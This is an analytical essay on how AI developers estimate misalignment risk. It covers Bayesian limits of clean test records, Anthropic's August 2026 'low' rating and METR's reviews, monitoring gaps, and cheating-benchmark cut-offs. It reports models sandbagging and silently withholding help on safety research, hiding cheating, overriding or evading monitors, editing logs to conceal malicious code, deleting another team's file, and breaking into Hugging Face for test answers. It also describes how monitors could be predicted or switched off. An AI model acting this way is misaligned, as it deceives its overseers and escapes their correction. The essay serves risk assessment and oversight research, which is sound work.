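The simplest explanation is that Astra was overcautious about work that looked risky, such as training other models to evade monitoring. When the instructions also told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by 50%. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it could not rule out motives Astra never wrote down. The behaviour still counts as misalignment, because a model with ethical objections should have stated them rather than appearing to cooperate.

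In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests. This failure was common enough that, by the 3/*n* rule, a random sample of 1,200 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. The harder problem is telling a model that holds back and does only 10% of a difficult task from one that is not good enough to do 16%. OpenAI could measure the gap only by comparing many matched tasks, because a monitor that judges one run at a time has no other results to compare that run with.

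### Why a clean record may change little

How far a clean record should lower the estimated risk depends on how often a dangerous model would also pass. Suppose that 10% of similar models are dangerous (the base rate), that safe models always pass, and that a dangerous model passes with probability *h*. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes:

P(dangerous | pass) = 0.1*h*/(0.1*h* + 0.9)

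| Chance that a dangerous model passes (*h*) | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

Passing a test lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.1% if dangerous models almost always fail the test, but only to 9.1% if nine in ten of them pass.

More tests help only against models that do not hide their misbehaviour. Suppose half of all dangerous models would recognise every test and behave well, while the other half would misbehave at some low rate whether or not they were being tested. Enough tests will catch the second half, so if a model keeps passing, its estimated risk falls to 5.3% but no further, even after 3 million clean runs. A developer with a cut-off of 1% could never get below it by running more tests of the same kind. It would need good reason to believe that no more than about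 9% of dangerous models could hide.

A clean record also does not settle disagreements about the base rate, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. People who started far apart remain almost as far apart in relative terms.

Developers can get some evidence about *h* by testing a model that they know is misaligned. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs. If runs are independent, such a model has less than a 1% chance of completing ten without attacking. A clean record on this test is therefore strong evidence against that kind of misalignment. It is much weaker evidence against misalignment that a model hides whenever it suspects a test, because the deliberately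 misaligned model was not designed to hide its misbehaviour.

### Are current models bad at hiding?

One reply is that *h* is still low because current models are poor at concealment. A model that planned to deceive its developers would have to keep the plan out of its written reasoning, disguise its actions and misbehave only at the right moments. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic argued in August 2026 that its models probably lack strong abilities of this kind, and this argument supports its "low" rating of overall risk.

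There is evidence for the reply. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that tested whether 13 models could change how they wrote their reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. They succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, and Mythos 5 often wrote down exactly what it was doing and why.

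Results from Astra weaken this evidence considerably. Financial Express reports that on a similar test of moderately long reasoning, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI has seen no sign of hidden codes in the model's reasoning, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

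These results mostly show what Astra can do on request, rather than whether it would hide anything on its own initiative. Models have already concealed things from people outside the companies without being asked. In AISI's exercise, after someone publicly challenged an agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. That falls well short of a long-term plan to deceive a developer, but developers can't assume that models conceal things only when told to.

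Thezvi also objects that the evidence for weak covert abilities comes from tests, where a model with strong covert abilities might hide them. The objection is reasonable, but a model would need to be quite good at hiding before it could convincingly pretend to be bad at it, so consistently poor results from several generations of weaker models are still informative. They are less informative about a model that has just become much better at controlling its reasoning.

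One way around the problem is to examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic tried this on the Mythos 5 transcript. The results weakly suggested that some of the model's statements expressed more confidence than its internal state, or were inconsistent with it. But one of the tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic trusts these methods less than it trusts reading the model's reasoning.

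## How did Anthropic arrive at a rating of "low", and does it hold up?

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models as "low", up from "very low" in all its earlier ratings. To reach the new rating, the company split the risk into parts and argued for how large each was, much as Carlsmith did with his six steps, but without assigning numbers. Outside reviewers at METR agreed that the risk was low. However, most of the argument depends on one claim, that the models have little ability to act covertly, and Anthropic does not seem to have tied the word "low" to any probability.

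### From "very low" to "low"

| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "Very low" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |

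The first rating came from a practice run, before Anthropic's policy required such reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time while evading detection, and less against other harms. The rating did not cover the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

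In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gave four reasons for a rating of "very low":

1. Similar earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous goals in wide use, so a new model trained in the same way was unlikely to have them.
2. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
4. It had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down or to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would struggle to do anything ambitious without someone noticing.

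As part of its support for the first reason, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power. No environment scored above 18, apart from a few on which the grading failed. Anthropic described this as an attempt to quantify its researchers' intuition. The scores are modest evidence, since nobody knows what score would be dangerous.

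Anthropic also warned that the argument from earlier models works only if the new model is similar to them and not dramatically more capable. Mythos Preview, which followed in April, was a large jump in capability, so this part of the case weakened. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still rated the model's risk "very low" but added that it was higher than before. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the document to say that its attempts to defeat its training monitors had covered only one key component of the system.

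Anthropic explained how a more careful model could pose more risk by comparing it to a seasoned mountain guide, whose clients may end up in greater danger than a novice's because they hire the guide for harder climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the analogy faulty because it treats the risk as a matter of trust between an expert and a client. The criticism is fair, since a guide's clients choose to climb and most people affected by AI have made no such choice. But Anthropic's point doesn't depend on the analogy. If a model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times as high.

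Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" for Mythos 5, although it noted that the general release of a related model, Fable 5, had created new ways for harm to arise. It corrected this document too, on 25 June, because an earlier version had given the rating as "low".

Anthropic issued the August rating after the Hugging Face incident and after discovering similar break-ins by its own models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but was not slowing development broadly.

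### How the August method works

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) defines misalignment as a property of a single computation. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's behavior and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Hidden scheming therefore counts even if the resulting answer looks harmless.

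The risk is then the total catastrophic harm that people should expect from all such computations after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk arises without anyone intending it and leads to harm through one of eight pathways Anthropic has identified. Uncovered risk also arises unintentionally but leads to harm in some other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system creates on purpose, for instance by planting harmful examples in the training data.

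The eight pathways are:

1. Making a weak effort across much of the research that matters for safety.
2. Deliberately undermining particular pieces of safety research.
3. Hiding flaws in code that later misaligned models could exploit.
4. Poisoning the training data of future models.
5. Escaping from the company's computers and operating independently.
6. Running unauthorised copies inside the company for a long time.
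7. Undermining research at other large AI developers.
8. Undermining decisions in major governments.

Anthropic splits the covered risk again, by what it knows about the misalignment and how widely it occurs. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to believe its models have. Unknown misalignment can be "pervasive", which means that it would affect a broad range of inputs and should therefore show up in training or testing, or "context-dependent", which means that it would appear only under conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss. For each of these three kinds,

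risk = *P* × *H* × *U*

where *P* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that the safeguards would fail to prevent.

The method up to this point is bookkeeping and would be hard to disagree with. The dispute is over the eight claims Anthropic uses to argue that the terms are small. The last column of the table shows how each claim would probably be affected if the first were false.

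| Claim | Main support | If models can act covertly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Poor results on tests of hidden reasoning and concealment | |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The bad behaviour seen so far was not catastrophic and mostly served the task | Weaker, because the worst behaviour may be out of sight |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training and tests showed no sign of it | Mostly fails |
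| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment is low | The same evidence, and the many steps a model would have to get right | Mostly fails |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | A model would need many attempts, and monitors would catch one | Mostly fails |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | The same safeguards, with less confidence | Mostly fails |
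| 7. The eight pathways are sufficient | Anthropic's own search for others | The list survives, but the defences on each pathway are weaker |
| 8. Risk from engineered misalignment is low | It is hard to create unnoticed, and few people would want a catastrophe | Partly survives, because it also depends on human motives |

### Why Anthropic wrote "low"

Anthropic chose "low" out of caution, though it wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" overall. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the report claim by claim in his newsletter, thezvi, notes that Anthropic considered the risk covered by the report to be very low based on those arguments. When Anthropic repeated the "low" rating for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it said the increase from "very low" was due to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

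Raising the rating was reasonable because the incidents showed that Anthropic had missed serious misbehaviour for some time. That is a reason to trust its other evidence less, even though hacking is not among the eight pathways. Anthropic also admitted that the Hugging Face incident had made it less confident that serious misalignment would be too clumsy to miss. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's runs in the AISI exercise.

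But Anthropic could have ruled out "very low" without appealing to caution. The total risk is the sum of three parts, so it cannot be smaller than any one of them. Anthropic rated the engineered part "low", and as Mowshowitz points out, this alone means the total must be at least "low". Either a "very low" rating was not possible in August, or Anthropic was using "low" in two different senses.

The February and August ratings are also not strictly comparable, because Anthropic narrowed its definition of the risk. The February definition included harm from "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but the August version leaves out honest mistakes. All else being equal, a narrower definition should lower the rating, so Anthropic's concern probably grew more than the change from "very low" to "low" suggests.

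The narrower definition may also leave out important dangers. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who observed that a model could cause a disaster by carelessly creating other AI agents that turn out to be misaligned. Under Anthropic's definition, the first model has only made an error. Any harm done by the new agents would count, but the tests on the first model would be designed to detect misalignment, not carelessness.

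### What happens if the first claim is false

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on to judge and restrain it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models had this ability, and it lists this possibility first among the limitations of its analysis.

An example with invented numbers shows how much could depend on it. The three factors in each product are the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm as a share of a full catastrophe, and the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

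| Kind of misalignment | Models cannot act covertly | Models can act covertly |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% | 100% × 0.1% × 50% = 0.05% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% × 10% × 40% = 0.04% | 10% × 10% × 90% = 0.90% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% × 1% × 10% = 0.01% | 30% × 5% × 50% = 0.75% |
| **Covered risk** | **0.06%** | **1.70%** |

The risk is 28 times higher in the second column because several factors get worse together. If there is a 10% chance that the models can act covertly, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.06% + 0.1 × 1.7%, or about 0.22%. That is nearly four times the risk from models that cannot act covertly, and three quarters of the overall risk comes from the 10% chance that the first claim is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg identified the same problem with very small estimates. More detail on the other seven claims would barely change the total, but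 stronger evidence for the first could reduce it by more than two thirds.

Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, although he doubts the test results that support it.

Anthropic had argued that models trained to misbehave do so in obvious ways, so real misalignment would be easy to spot. It then trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. This model cheated significantly less when the task was presented as a test for cheating, reasoning that the test rewarded not cheating. When researchers said they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or override the monitor. In situations with no sign of a score or a grader, it looked well aligned. The experiment was still in progress, and Anthropic had deliberately pushed the model in this direction, but the result is a fairly clear example of context-dependent misalignment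 that some ordinary tests would miss.

Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. A model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has a good opportunity to gain something. Such a model could be more dangerous than one that misbehaves all the time.

### Would the monitors notice?

The argument that safeguards would prevent most of the harm has four steps. A model trying to cause a catastrophe would have to make many attempts, many of those attempts would be monitored, monitoring would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then stop the rest.

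If the attempts are independent, monitoring would probably catch at least one of many. One of Anthropic's two main monitors examines a quarter of the potentially impactful actions that common coding agents take, including the instructions they received. If it flagged half of the harmful actions it saw (an invented figure), it would have a 12.5% chance of catching each attempt and about a 7% chance (0.875<sup>20</sup>) of missing 20 in a row. The other monitor examines all the output from the most common agent systems, but not the instructions, and would lower the chance of missing all 20 further.

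This no longer holds if the model can choose where to act. Anthropic concedes that its monitors miss some uses of agents, that a sufficiently well-informed model could in principle predict which ones, and that the monitoring has simple off switches. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's most important weaknesses, neither named these. That is mildly reassuring only if the models answered as well as they could, which again depends on the first claim.

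Catching an attempt also requires someone to act on the flag. A second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, so that researchers can review around 50 of the remaining cases by hand each week. In two of Anthropic's tests, this stage also discarded most of the real problems. A model that keeps causing problems will still be caught eventually if the filter discards them roughly at random, but if it consistently discards the same kind, a model could go on causing that kind indefinitely.

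Mowshowitz's most persuasive objection is that Anthropic argues it would notice if its models went badly wrong, yet it learned of their break-ins only when it searched old runs after the Hugging Face incident. Although those runs were tests rather than ordinary internal work, they are the best available record of how Anthropic's monitoring performed when a model did something seriously harmful, and it performed poorly.

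He also objects to Anthropic's claim about pervasive misalignment, the one it is least confident in. If such misalignment exists without anyone knowing, it has already escaped detection, so it is odd to expect the same safeguards to contain it. Anthropic says only that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to do so, and relies mainly on the argument that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

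He considers the eight pathways useful but insufficient. Anthropic designed its defences with these pathways in mind, so success against them is weak evidence that the defences would stop a danger nobody thought of. The Hugging Face incident supports his view. Most of what went wrong was a side effect of agents trying to pass a test, and it does not fit any of the eight pathways well.

Mowshowitz became slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. He still considers a near-term catastrophe unlikely, but is inclined to rate the risk "medium". He also credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot of alarming information that it could have withheld.

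### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since the pilot. For that first review, METR (2025) received the unredacted text, an internal critique by Anthropic's own staff, samples of test data and some of the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. It agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) again agreed with the overall conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, though it found some of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic revised its text during this review, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February version and a 3 March version.

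The third review was less favourable. It covered the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) that rated the risk from automated research as "very low". In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". The report had 45 pages on sabotage and only five on automated research. The risk may still have been very low, since the criticism was of the argument for that rating. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published an updated review that took them into account.

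METR reviewed the August ratings twice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

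For the second review, on automated research, METR had much more access to Anthropic's unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Anthropic also believed that those models had not reached its early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but METR found it plausible that they had already crossed it.

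So METR could accept the risk rating while doubting the judgement about the threshold. Anthropic's few commitments to delay development depend on that threshold, not on whether a report rates the risk "low" or "very low", so an error about the threshold could affect what the company does even if the risk rating is right.

METR's agreement is significant evidence, particularly because METR had shown in May that it was willing to reject an argument. The agreement is weaker evidence about misalignment than about automated research, since Jurkovic and colleagues could check whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence but had no independent access to that evidence. If Anthropic's monitors had missed something, a review based only on Anthropic's report would probably have missed it too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request its own outside review but had not done so for the August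 report.

### What probability does "low" stand for?

Mowshowitz could find no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, so he called the conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic also uses the words inconsistently. In the February report's summary table, it rates three of four risks "very low", two of them with the addition "but not negligible", but in the text below the table it describes all four as "low". According to Mowshowitz, the August report also retroactively changes a February rating from "very low" to "low", though this is in the part on chemical and biological weapons.

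People differ greatly in how they interpret words like these. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 intelligence report that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por found that readers of climate change reports tended to interpret terms such as "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the reports' numerical definitions, even when they could look up those definitions.

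The range could be much wider for catastrophic risks. Kent's colleagues differed by a factor of four, but someone could reasonably call both a 1% and a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe "very low", and those differ by a factor of 10,000.

Anthropic does give a number for one part of the risk. In February, it said it was most concerned about sabotage that would make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is otherwise 10%, and successful sabotage would raise it to 15%. If "very low" means a 1% chance of sabotage, the models add 0.01 × 5, or 0.05, percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If it means a 0.1% chance, they add 0.005 percentage points. In the earlier example of human extinction, a $1 trillion halt broke even at 0.025%, which lies between the two, so a government could read the same rating as a reason to stop the models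 or to leave them running.

The rating also lacks a time window. It covers the models that Anthropic had on a certain date, including harm they might do by corrupting later models, but not dangers that later models will create by themselves. Evan Hubinger could therefore, without contradiction, help review the pilot, which gave a rating of "very low", and also put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Someone who read only the rating could easily misjudge what Anthropic's researchers expect.

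### Would numbers be better?

Anthropic's clearest reason for avoiding numbers appears in the August section on automated research. It says the probabilities are "difficult to assess" and its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. For sabotage, it described two situations in February instead of giving a number. It would consider a major impact very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything that unreliable models did, but "highly plausible" if models did important technical work with very little human oversight, as senior employees do.

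These descriptions are in some ways more useful than a percentage, because outsiders can check which is closer to reality. Anthropic seems to be moving towards the second description. Claude Opus 4.8 now reviews proposed changes to the company's code, and Mowshowitz infers that humans no longer do most of these reviews. Anthropic would reply that its models lack dangerous goals and that monitoring has partly replaced human oversight. That may be true, but the rating now depends more on the models' goals and on monitoring than it did in February.

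Another good reason for caution about numbers is that a calculation can easily make guesses look precise, as the bowtie study showed. Publishing a number would also give Anthropic a stronger incentive to keep the number low, since journalists and regulators would notice any increase. Because Anthropic expressed its rating in words, it could raise the rating in August without having to defend a particular probability, which may have made it easier to be candid.

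But a verbal rating still depends on rough probabilities. Multiplying the three terms in Anthropic's formula requires some idea of how large they are, because "high × low × low" has no definite result. Whoever decided that the covered risk was "very low" must have had rough magnitudes in mind. Leaving them out makes it harder for METR or anyone else to find a mistake, such as the apparent conflict between a "low" engineered risk and a "very low" total.

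Budescu and colleagues found that readers understood the climate reports better when a numerical range appeared next to each term. Anthropic could do the same, even without a consensus, by publishing the spread of its researchers' estimates. If the estimates ran from 0.01% to 2%, readers would learn that some of the people who know the models best think the risk is 200 times higher than others do.

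## How much do decisions change when the cut-off moves?

Moving a cut-off changes a decision only if a score lies between the old position and the new one. On one cheating test from 2026, the cut-off for five leading models could move from 10% to 50% without changing any verdict. On another from that year, moving it from 7% to 15% would cut the number of flagged models from five to none. Estimates of catastrophic risk are far more uncertain than these scores, and how people summarise an uncertain estimate can matter more than the exact cut-off.

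### Real scores: how often AI agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures "reward hacking", in which an agent takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

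The table shows which of five models each cut-off would flag.

| Model | Cheating rate | 1% cut-off | 5% cut-off | 10% cut-off | 60% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Flagged | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Flagged | Flagged | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | – |
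| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Moving the cut-off between 1% and 10% changes the decision for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. No decision changes between 10% and 50%, so a regulator choosing between 15% and 40% could pick either. But this result is specific to these five models, and the next model's risk could fall in that range.

The lower cut-offs also require more precision than the test offers. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. If that came to 125 runs per model, a rate of 0.8% is a single run, and the 95% interval stretches from about 0.02% to 4.4%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% would be ten runs, with an interval from about 4% to 14%, so a repeat of the same test could easily put it on the other side of either 5% or 10%. (Some of the published rates do not correspond to a whole number of runs out of 125, so Gray Swan must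 have counted or averaged a little differently.)

Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI's models took the top places in Gray Swan's ranking. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings. There is no evidence of bias, but a regulator that attached penalties to these scores would probably want a second source.

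The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly ban. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the institute ran 475 hacking tests on each model. The table adds 95% intervals, calculated as if all the runs were independent.

| Model | Cheating rate | 95% interval |
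|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3% to 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9% to 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8% to 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8% to 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.6% |

A 10% cut-off would flag all three OpenAI models and clear both of Anthropic's, but only GPT-5.4 is clearly on one side of it. It would take roughly 2,000 runs, about four times as many, to show that a model with GPT-5.5's rate was really above 10%.

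The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* treats these rates as lower bounds because the institute may have missed some cheating. If the institute caught less than 78% of Mythos Preview's cheating, the true rate would be above 10%, and the cut-off should have flagged all five models.

The way testers detect cheating can matter even more. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. If testers had counted only the cheating that a model called wrong, GPT-5.4's rate would have been about 7% or less, and a 10% cut-off would have flagged no models. In some of the other cases, the model may have honestly misunderstood the rules, so the cheating rates may also overstate misalignment.

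A developer can get a different verdict by choosing a different test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest probability of cheating on it, at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%. On Gray Swan's test, the same model scored 4.1%. With a cut-off of either 5% or 10%, Opus 5.5 would fail CheatBench and pass Gray Swan's test. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating, so the score also depends on how the task is worded.

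None of these rates is a probability of catastrophe. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of its tasks could do enormous damage if one of those tasks is high-stakes, even though an agent that cheats on 60% may do nothing worse than waste its users' time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, and that models may cheat more severely when stuck. The harm per case can therefore rise even as the rate falls.

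Cheating is still relevant to the larger risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test, and IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misalignment. But nobody knows how to convert a cheating rate into a risk of losing control. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds this kind of weakness common. It calls for probabilistic measures and a better account of how each score relates to the world outside the test. Until such an account exists, a cut-off on a cheating rate can sensibly trigger a closer look at a model but not an emergency response.

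### False alarms and misses

Even if a developer had a score that tracked real danger, the developer would still have to trade false alarms against misses. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, 100 of 10,000 systems are dangerous. A low cut-off flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the safe ones, while a high cut-off flags 60% and 1%. The table shows the results for each cut-off.

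| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Dangerous systems missed | 10 | 40 |
| Safe systems flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged system is dangerous | 15% | 38% |
| Chance that an unflagged system is dangerous | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Most alarms are false at either cut-off because there are 99 safe systems for every dangerous one. At the low cut-off, even a 5% error rate on safe systems produces more than five false alarms for each real one. An alarm at the high cut-off is far more likely to be real, but that cut-off misses four in ten dangerous systems.

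Raising the cut-off avoids 396 false alarms but causes 30 more misses, so it is worth doing only if a miss is less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm (396/30). By the earlier break-even figures for a $1 trillion halt, a miss would be about four times as bad as a false alarm if the danger was a $10 trillion economic disaster, and about 4,000 times as bad if it was human extinction. The high cut-off would therefore be better for the economic disaster and the low one for extinction, even though the alarm is equally accurate in both cases.

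The base rate, meaning the share of systems that are dangerous, matters just as much. The next table varies it and keeps the alarm the same.

| Share of systems that are dangerous | Alarms that are right, low cut-off | Alarms that are right, high cut-off | The low cut-off is better if a miss costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 133 times as much as a false alarm |
| 1% | 15% | 38% | 13 times as much |
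| 10% | 67% | 87% | 1.2 times as much |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, someone who thinks one system in 1,000 is dangerous should prefer the high cut-off, and someone who thinks one in 100 is dangerous should prefer the low one. They could disagree in this way even if they agreed completely about how well the alarm works. Such disagreements are likely, since experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by a factor of more than 100.

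This comparison assumes that people respond to every alarm in the same way, but staff who see five or six false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss alarms. If they ignored a third of the real warnings, the low cut-off would lead them to act on only 60 dangerous systems, the same number as the high cut-off, and they would still have more false alarms to deal with. Staff can also review a real warning and not act on it, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June when they let the test continue.

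### When the median and the mean disagree

A cut-off on estimated risk raises another problem, because the estimate is rarely a single number. Experts disagree so widely that an honest safety team might give 0.1% as its best guess for the yearly risk of catastrophe, with 90% confidence that the right figure lies between 0.001% and 10%. Suppose the team also thinks its guess is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, describes this kind of uncertainty.

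The chance that the risk exceeds a 1% cut-off follows in three steps:

1. In powers of ten, the median is −3 (0.1%), and the 90% range runs from −5 to −1.
2. On a bell curve, the 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the middle. One standard deviation is therefore 2/1.645, or about 1.22 powers of ten.
3. The cut-off of 1% is one power of ten above the median, or about 0.82 standard deviations. The chance of exceeding it is about 21%.

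Whether the team's estimate is above the cut-off depends on which part of the distribution the policy refers to.

| Summary of the same estimate | Value | Above a 1% cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 90% range | 0.001% | No |
| Median | 0.1% | No |
| Mean | 2.5% | Yes |
| Upper end of the 90% range | 10% | Yes |

The mean is 25 times the median because very high values pull it up. About three quarters of the mean comes from the 5% chance that the risk is above 10%. The median doesn't depend on how high the risk is in those cases, so it would still be 0.1% if the risk in all of them were 100%.

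The mean is in principle the right choice for deciding whether to act, because the break-even rule needs an average. A 5% chance that a model is extremely dangerous is part of the risk the team is running.

The mean is hard to estimate in practice because it depends mostly on the top of the distribution, which the team knows least about. The usual formula for the mean of a log-normal distribution gives 5.0% here rather than 2.5%, because the curve assigns a small chance (about 0.7%) to risks above 100%, which are impossible. The table's figure counts those cases as 100%. A technical choice about the shape of the curve can therefore double or halve the mean, and a company that wanted to stay below its cut-off could make such choices without saying anything false.

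The mean also depends on how uncertain the team is. If the team kept the same median but narrowed the 90% range to between 0.01% and 1%, the mean would fall from 2.5% to about 0.27%, which is below the cut-off. A company could therefore get below the cut-off by being overconfident. It could not count on honest research to lower the mean, because new evidence could instead show that the risk is at the high end of the range. As with the asteroid, well-founded estimates do not move in a predictable direction on average.

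The exact cut-off matters less than the choice of statistic. Doubling the cut-off from 1% to 2% lowers the chance that the risk exceeds it from 21% to 14%, but the median is still below the cut-off and the mean is still above it, so neither verdict changes. The two verdicts disagree for every cut-off between 0.1% and 2.5%, so a policy that sets a 1% cut-off without naming a statistic leaves it unclear whether to trigger a response.

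Some existing policies come close to naming a statistic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat a model as past certain capability thresholds when they "cannot rule out" that it has crossed them. Applied to risk, this would mean using the upper end of the range. With a 95% standard of proof, the team in the example would have to act at any cut-off below 10%. If the policy instead required 95% confidence that the risk was *above* the cut-off, the team would have to act only at cut-offs below 0.001%. Shifting the burden of proof alone changes the cut-off below which the team must act by a factor of 10,000.

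### A model of two competing pools of AI labour

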